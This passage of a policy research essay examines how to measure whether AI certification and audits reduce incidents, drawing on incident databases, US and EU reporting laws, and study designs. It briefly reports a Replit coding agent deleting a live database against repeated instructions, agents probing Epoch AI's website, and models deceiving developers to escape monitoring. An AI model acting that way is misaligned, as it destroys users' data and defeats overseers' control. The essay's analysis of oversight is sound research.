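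This comparison makes the database look slightly less useful than it is, because the 75 incidents include crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising. When the researchers read the reports, excluded the Teslas and focused on California, they could identify when Waymo and Cruise arrived and when Cruise left. They recommend that panels of experts interpret incident data in this way. But they acknowledge that knowing when more cars arrived does not establish whether each car became safer.

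Most AI has no usage record equivalent to a mileage report. For deepfakes, the researchers measured exposure by how many developers had starred (roughly, bookmarked) eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved the weight of each star every two years. A program with 1,000 stars might have produced a hundred deepfakes or a million, so a rate per star is a poor measure of the risk per use.

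### Matching an incident to a certificate

Researchers studying certification need to know which company's system failed. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) show in *Whose Risks Count?* that researchers can often identify the company. They combined three public databases and removed duplicates and cases without actual harm. They then used a language model to identify, from each record and its news articles, the organisations that had provided or deployed the AI system. They matched these to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

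| Stage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Distinct incidents since 2016 | 9,001 |
| Involving at least one company registered with the SEC | 2,230 |
| With company filings from both before and after | 1,901 |
| Of these, with a known date when the harm began | 1,036 |

The purpose was to see whether companies had warned investors. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Filings mentioned the type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves appeared in a company's filings, so filings can't replace news reports as a source of cases.

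Researchers could apply the same method to certification records instead of SEC filings, but matching the company isn't enough, as with Amazon Q Developer. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute both incidents to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but a certificate held by Google Cloud wouldn't necessarily cover either product. A researcher would need to know the certificate's scope on the day of the failure and the version of the product involved. News reports often omit the version. In case 1828, AI agents run by a testing company tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch chose not to name the models in its account because it hadn't verified which ones were involved.

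It is also often unclear when the harm began, so for 865 of the 1,901 incidents the researchers had to use the date in the database. Suppose a product starts harming people in March, its maker gets a certificate in June and a newspaper finds out in August. The incident would look like a failure of a certified product if it were dated by the newspaper story. The choice of date hardly changed the researchers' own results, but they were comparing incidents with yearly and quarterly filings. It could matter more for certificates, which can begin or end on any day.

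The hardest gap to fill is the missing data on firms that get little press coverage. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. They have enormous numbers of users, but they also get far more press coverage than a company selling scheduling software to clinics. The study also leaves out private companies, although OpenAI alone had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. If a small uncertified firm has no recorded incidents, a researcher can't tell whether its product works well or its failures never made the news. PwC had the same problem, and its 2% rate depends on a guess about how many incidents go unreported.

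### How AI agents fail

Knowing the cause of a failure would help a researcher judge whether certification could have prevented it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public cases involving AI agents and similar systems, and records what triggered each failure and how independently the system was acting. In one case, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything.

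No attacker was involved in 92 of the cases, and 87 of these did real harm. A certifier that tests agents only by attacking them would miss this kind of failure. InjecAgent, a published set of 1,054 security tests, consists entirely of attacks.

The registry can't show how often agents fail or whether safeguards work. Real harm occurred in 38% of the cases, but that share depends on how many weaknesses and demonstrations researchers and companies publish. They contributed 285 such records, of which only five involved real harm. If they published twice as many, the share would drop even if deployed agents behaved the same. In 390 of the 487 cases, it's unclear from the sources whether a safeguard held or failed. The researchers behind the registry work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

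### What reporting laws will add

New laws are starting to require some companies to report failures even when the press hasn't covered them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues list the reporting deadlines for California and the EU.

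| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Must the reports be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No |

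The American laws cover very few events. California's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York adopted the same definition. A hiring tool wrongly rejecting thousands of people wouldn't qualify, and most companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate don't build frontier models. These reports could be very valuable for preventing disasters, but there will probably be too few to compare certified with uncertified firms.

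The EU's rules would be more useful for that comparison. They cover many more companies, and a "serious incident" includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count. Most of the act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025.

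Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports will go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. SB 53 requires California's emergency services office to produce a yearly summary from 2027, but the summary will be anonymised, so nobody could match its incidents to certificates. Researchers would need confidential access to the original reports, and would still need to know how much people had used each system.

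### Why certified firms may report more

Certification could raise the number of reported incidents while reducing the number that occur. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor their systems, so certified firms will probably find more of their own failures. In September 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned that a radiology study had used patients' data in AI tools without authorisation. It notified patients, and the AI Incident Database recorded an incident. The same mistake at a hospital that never noticed it would go unrecorded.

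Kumar and colleagues observe that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in their registry. Certification is supposed to encourage the same habits, though the observation isn't specific to certified firms. Incident records can also depend heavily on a company's own diligence, because automated monitoring misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

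Better record-keeping can hide much of a certificate's benefit, as it could for workplace injuries, and a larger change in reporting can make certification look harmful. Suppose two groups of firms each have 100 incidents a year and report 40 of them. One group becomes certified, which prevents 20 of its incidents and raises the share it reports from 40% to 60%. That group now reports 48 incidents (60% of 80), while the other still reports 40. Difference-in-differences would show that certification increased incidents by 20%, when it had reduced them by 20%. The method can't remove this bias, because reporting and safety change at the same time.

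The bias would run the other way if companies reported less for fear of losing their certificates. Incidents that outsiders discover help check for both problems. If customers and journalists independently find a fifth of all incidents in each group, they would find 20 at the first group's firms before certification and 16 afterwards, which is the correct 20% reduction. This works only if certification doesn't also change what outsiders can see, for example by giving customers a new way to complain.

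## What study would show whether AI certification works?

In the most convincing study, researchers would offer free certification to a random half of a large group of AI companies and later compare how often each half's systems failed. Nobody appears to have run such a study. It would need thousands of companies, so it might work for makers of hiring tools or customer-service chatbots, but not for the few developers of the most capable models. For those developers, researchers can study the narrower question of whether auditors find the faults that exist.

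### The records a study would need

| Record | What it should contain | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The product, the AI model inside it and the date of each update | A fault in one version counts against another |
| Certificate | The systems covered, and the start and end dates | Failures of products outside the certificate count against it |
| Audit findings | Each fault, how serious it was and when the company fixed it | A bare pass looks the same as an easy one |
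| Refusals | Companies that failed, withdrew or lost a certificate | Nobody can tell how selective the certifier is |
| Usage | Decisions, conversations or hours of agent work each month | There is no incident rate, only a count |
| Incidents | Severity, the date the harm began and who discovered it | Better reporting looks like worse safety |
| Uncertified systems | The same version, usage and incident records | There is nothing to compare with |

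The last row is the hardest to fill, because a certifier has no contract with companies it doesn't certify. A large customer could collect the records instead. For example, a hospital group that buys AI from 200 suppliers could require all of them, certified or not, to report usage and incidents in the same format. Companies' names could stay confidential as long as researchers could match each incident to the right product and version.

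California recently missed a chance to collect some of this evidence. Its SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary scheme in which the state designates organisations to assess AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on whether the systems they assessed later failed. The June version of the bill, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether the state's standards worked, but the enacted text omits this provision.

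### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

A matched comparison is the cheapest design. Researchers could pair each certified maker of customer-service chatbots with an uncertified one of similar size that uses the same underlying model and serves the same industry. However, the certified companies may have been more careful to begin with, as the Danish workplaces were. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing something certification shouldn't affect, such as mistakes in the companies' invoices. If certified companies also make fewer of those, they are probably just better run.

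Because companies get certified in different years, a staggered difference-in-differences study could compare companies certified in 2027 with companies not certified until 2029. Both groups chose to apply, so they are probably more alike than applicants and non-applicants. But companies may choose when to apply for reasons related to safety, such as a recent scandal.

The analyst also has to avoid using already certified companies as the comparison group. Suppose certification prevents five incidents per company in the first year and ten in each later year. Between 2027 and 2028, incidents per company fall by five both at companies certified in 2028 and at those certified in 2027. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of zero, although certification prevented incidents in both groups.

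A legal threshold can remove much of companies' choice about whether to certify. A law might, for example, require certification for any hiring tool that screens more than 10,000 applicants a year. Tools that screen 9,900 and 10,100 should be very similar, so a sharp drop in wrongful rejections just above the threshold would be good evidence that certification works. The main threat is that companies may deliberately stay below it. If 60 tools screen between 9,500 and 10,000 applicants and only 20 screen between 10,000 and 10,500, some companies are probably avoiding the law, and the two groups are no longer alike. Even without such avoidance, the result would apply only to tools near the threshold.

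The Gujarat experiment included randomly assigning auditors, and a similar study of AI certification may soon be able to draw auditors from a California registry. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the registry, along with SB 813. An earlier version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, set a January 2029 deadline for the registry.

Researchers could rate each auditor's strictness from its audits of other clients, then compare companies that drew a strict auditor with companies that drew a lenient one. Fewer incidents in the first group would be evidence that strict audits reduce incidents. However, strict auditors may also be more skilled, which could explain the difference. Every company in the study would also have an audit, so the study couldn't show whether a lenient audit is better than none.

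Offering subsidised certification at random would come closest to showing whether it works. If a government can afford to subsidise only half the companies that want a certificate, it could choose them by lottery. Researchers would then compare all the winners with all the losers, including winners who never got certified, because the companies that follow through may be more careful to begin with. Suppose 18% of winners and 20% of losers have an incident in a year, and half the winners but none of the losers get certified. The offer reduced the incident rate by two percentage points across all winners, so certification reduced it by about four points among those that got certified.

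The main threat to this design is that certified companies may find and report more of their own incidents, which a lottery doesn't prevent. Researchers could measure some failures themselves, for example by sending the same 1,000 fictitious job applications to every company's hiring tool. This test wouldn't count real harm, but it would measure both groups the same way.

### How many companies it would take

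For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of companies needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the chance that an uncertified company has an incident in a year and p₂ is the chance for a certified one. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

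PwC assumed that 2% of companies have an incident each year. If certification cuts this by a fifth, to 1.6%, the calculation is:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.
2. The sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0157, or about 0.0353.
3. The difference between the rates is 0.004, and its square is 0.000016.
4. 7.84 × 0.0353 / 0.000016 is about 17,300 companies in each group.

The result depends heavily on how common incidents are.

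| Yearly chance of an incident | Companies per group to detect a 20% cut | To detect a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (incidents that reach the AI Incident Database) | 1.76 million | 235,000 |
| 2% (PwC's assumption) | 17,300 | 2,300 |
| 20% | 1,440 | 200 |
| 78% (implied by Infosys's survey) | 130 | About 20 |

If about 500 organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, they would take about 35 years to provide the 17,300 company-years needed at PwC's rate. Adding more uncertified companies would help, but even with an unlimited number, the study would need about 7,700 certified ones.

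Real studies would often need more companies than the formula suggests. If half the companies that are offered free certification accept it and none of the others get certified, a 20% reduction among those that accept is only a 10% reduction across the whole group that received the offer. At the 2% rate, the number of companies needed in each group rises from 17,300 to about 73,000.

The study also needs more companies if many of them share a supplier. Suppose the companies fall into sets of 100 that use the same underlying model, and each set is either entirely certified or entirely uncertified. If the correlation between incidents at two companies in a set is 0.01, the study needs about twice as many companies (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99). Certifying half of each set avoids most of this problem, because a faulty update then affects both certified and uncertified companies.

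### Whether mild failures can stand in for severe ones

The easiest way to make a study smaller is to count common, less serious failures, such as a chatbot promising a refund the company doesn't offer. But certification might reduce these failures without making a disaster less likely.

Workplace safety researchers disagree about a similar problem. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues analysed 15 years of records from ten construction organisations and found no association between deaths and the recordable injury rate, which counts every injury that needs more than first aid. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that an organisation needed over 100 months of data before its past rate was much use for predicting its future rate. They advise companies not to use the rate to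 judge safety measures.

The reported total of 3.26 trillion worker-hours must be a mistake, because it would require more than 100 million people working full-time for 15 years. Writing "trillion" instead of "billion" would explain the error and needn't affect the other results. But the study covered ten organisations, which probably had few deaths, so it could easily have missed a real association.

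Larger studies have found a link between workplace incidents and later deaths. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used data from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that more severe incidents had a stronger effect on the chance of a later death at the same workplace, though the pattern depended on how the study grouped incidents by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a study of American mines, found that less severe incidents can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats.

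Workplaces with more mild incidents therefore seem to be more dangerous, but preventing those incidents doesn't necessarily prevent deaths. For example, a company that gives its workers better gloves will have fewer cut fingers but just as many falls from scaffolds.

For AI, it is best to count mild failures that have the same cause as the severe ones. If the worry is that an agent will delete a company's database, researchers could count how often agents delete single files without permission. Wrong answers about refunds would be easier to find but a poor substitute. A study could also base its sample size on mild failures and still record severe ones, in case one rises while the other falls.

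### Testing auditors when there are only a few developers

None of these comparisons can work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Suppose there are ten of them, five audited and five unaudited, and each unaudited developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. Even if audits prevented every catastrophe, there would be a 60% chance that neither group had one in ten years.

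Counting milder failures doesn't solve the problem, because a study of ten developers would still compare only five companies with five others, even if they had billions of conversations between them. Differences in the companies' models, customers or security could explain almost any gap between the two groups. Researchers can still learn something from the auditors' work.

An auditor could record the probability of specific events before they happen, for example a 10% chance that the company will release a model in the next year without finishing its own required tests. A researcher would then score the predictions by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averaging the results, so a lower score means more accurate predictions.

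Suppose an auditor makes predictions about 20 events, and five of them happen. The auditor gave six events a 70% chance, and four of them happened. The other 14 got a 10% chance, and one happened. The auditor's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.114. Someone who knew only that a quarter of the events would happen, and so gave each a 25% chance, would score 0.188. The auditor therefore knew something about which events were likely. Such predictions test an auditor's judgement about events that can happen within a year, and good judgement about those may not extend to catastrophes.

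Established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, which are events that almost caused harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. Near misses can show whether one safeguard catches what another misses. Suppose an AI agent attempts a forbidden action 10,000 times, and a company has three safeguards that each miss 1% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, about 100 attempts get past the first, about one of those also gets past the second, and the chance that any gets past all three is about 1%. But if 30 of those 100 attempts also get past the second, the two safeguards share a weakness and the company is in much more danger than it thought.

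Someone independent could plant known faults in a copy of a company's systems and records and count how many an auditor finds. The faults might include a log that shows a skipped safety test or a switched-off monitor. If the auditor finds 14 out of 20, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. If the same auditor also finds seven real faults, and real faults are equally hard to find, the company probably has about ten, so the auditor missed about three. The assumption that they are equally hard to find is the main weakness, because the most dangerous real faults may be ones that nobody would think to plant. The company shouldn't choose the planted faults, since it would have a reason to make them easy to find.

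When a second team repeats an audit without seeing the first team's results, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about four. This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for everybody to find, which seems likely when both teams have similar training and use the same methods.

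An auditor who did well on all four tests would be much more credible, but the tests would not show that audits prevent harm, because a company might read an accurate report and change nothing.

### What Illinois's audits could reveal

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

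The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

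These reports could show whether companies follow their own safety policies, which outsiders mostly can't see now. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation, so companies will probably care about the findings. After a few years, researchers could check whether companies fix the problems auditors report, and whether a new auditor finds problems the previous one missed.

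The audits won't show whether the frameworks prevent harm. A developer writes its own framework and decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, so it could follow a weak framework perfectly. The act requires every large frontier developer to have an audit, so there is no unaudited group to compare them with. Comparing developers just above and below $500 million in revenue wouldn't help, because there are very few of them and the duty to have a framework starts at the same threshold.

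Researchers will also find it hard to connect the audits with later incidents. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but these incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's yearly summaries, which begin by January 2029, will be anonymised and aggregated. The law also gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers must keep the full audit reports while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a later investigation might obtain them.

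Researchers could still use 2027 to measure compliance before the mandatory audits begin. California has required frontier developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so most of the companies that Illinois covers should already have one. Some of them could agree to a trial audit in 2027, with the same auditor and methods they will use in 2028. If the 2028 audits found fewer deviations from their frameworks, that would be some evidence that mandatory audits improve compliance, though other factors, such as new laws elsewhere, could also explain the drop.

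### Whether to require audits before proof exists

The best argument for acting now is that much of the evidence can come only from running a scheme. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that the way to learn which tests are appropriate is "to prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Brundage and colleagues likewise expect auditing to create a system for improving standards based on real outcomes. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, with powers to block a release.

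Waiting for proof could also be very expensive. SB 315 counts an incident as catastrophic if, for example, it does more than $1 billion of damage. An audit that costs $2 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. No study of ten developers could detect so small a change, so a government that insisted on proof would never require the audit, even if it was worth the money.

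Opponents reply that the people and standards needed for good audits don't exist yet. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The Chamber and trade groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but they are right that standards are missing. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and there is little agreement on what those are for frontier AI.

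An untested scheme can also do harm by creating false confidence. Suppose certification cuts a system's failure rate by 20%, but buyers trust the certificate and use the system 30% more. Total failures rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. The benefits of the extra use may outweigh the added failures. But if certification doesn't reduce the failure rate, total failures rise by 30%, and the buyers who chose the system for its safety have been misled. The Chamber expects bad audits to reduce trust instead. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust".

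A bad audit damages an auditor's reputation only if somebody finds out about it. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters, that auditors have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. Andersen was exposed because Enron went bankrupt, but an AI auditor could miss serious faults for years without any visible disaster.

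The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for a scheme that includes a way of finding out whether it works. California's SB 813 takes some precautions against reading too much into an audit, but they don't produce evidence about whether audits work. The state must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system, and in a lawsuit over harm an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

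The shortage of auditors could make a good study possible. If a government wanted to require certification for 3,000 makers of hiring tools but auditors could handle only 1,500 in the first year, it could draw lots to decide who went first. Every company would eventually get certified, and for a year the other 1,500 would be a fair comparison group. If about a fifth of uncertified companies had a detectable failure each year, the sample would be just large enough to detect a 20% reduction in that rate. There are too few frontier developers for a lottery to help, so a law that covers them would have to require testing the auditors with planted faults and repeat audits, neither of which SB 315 requires.
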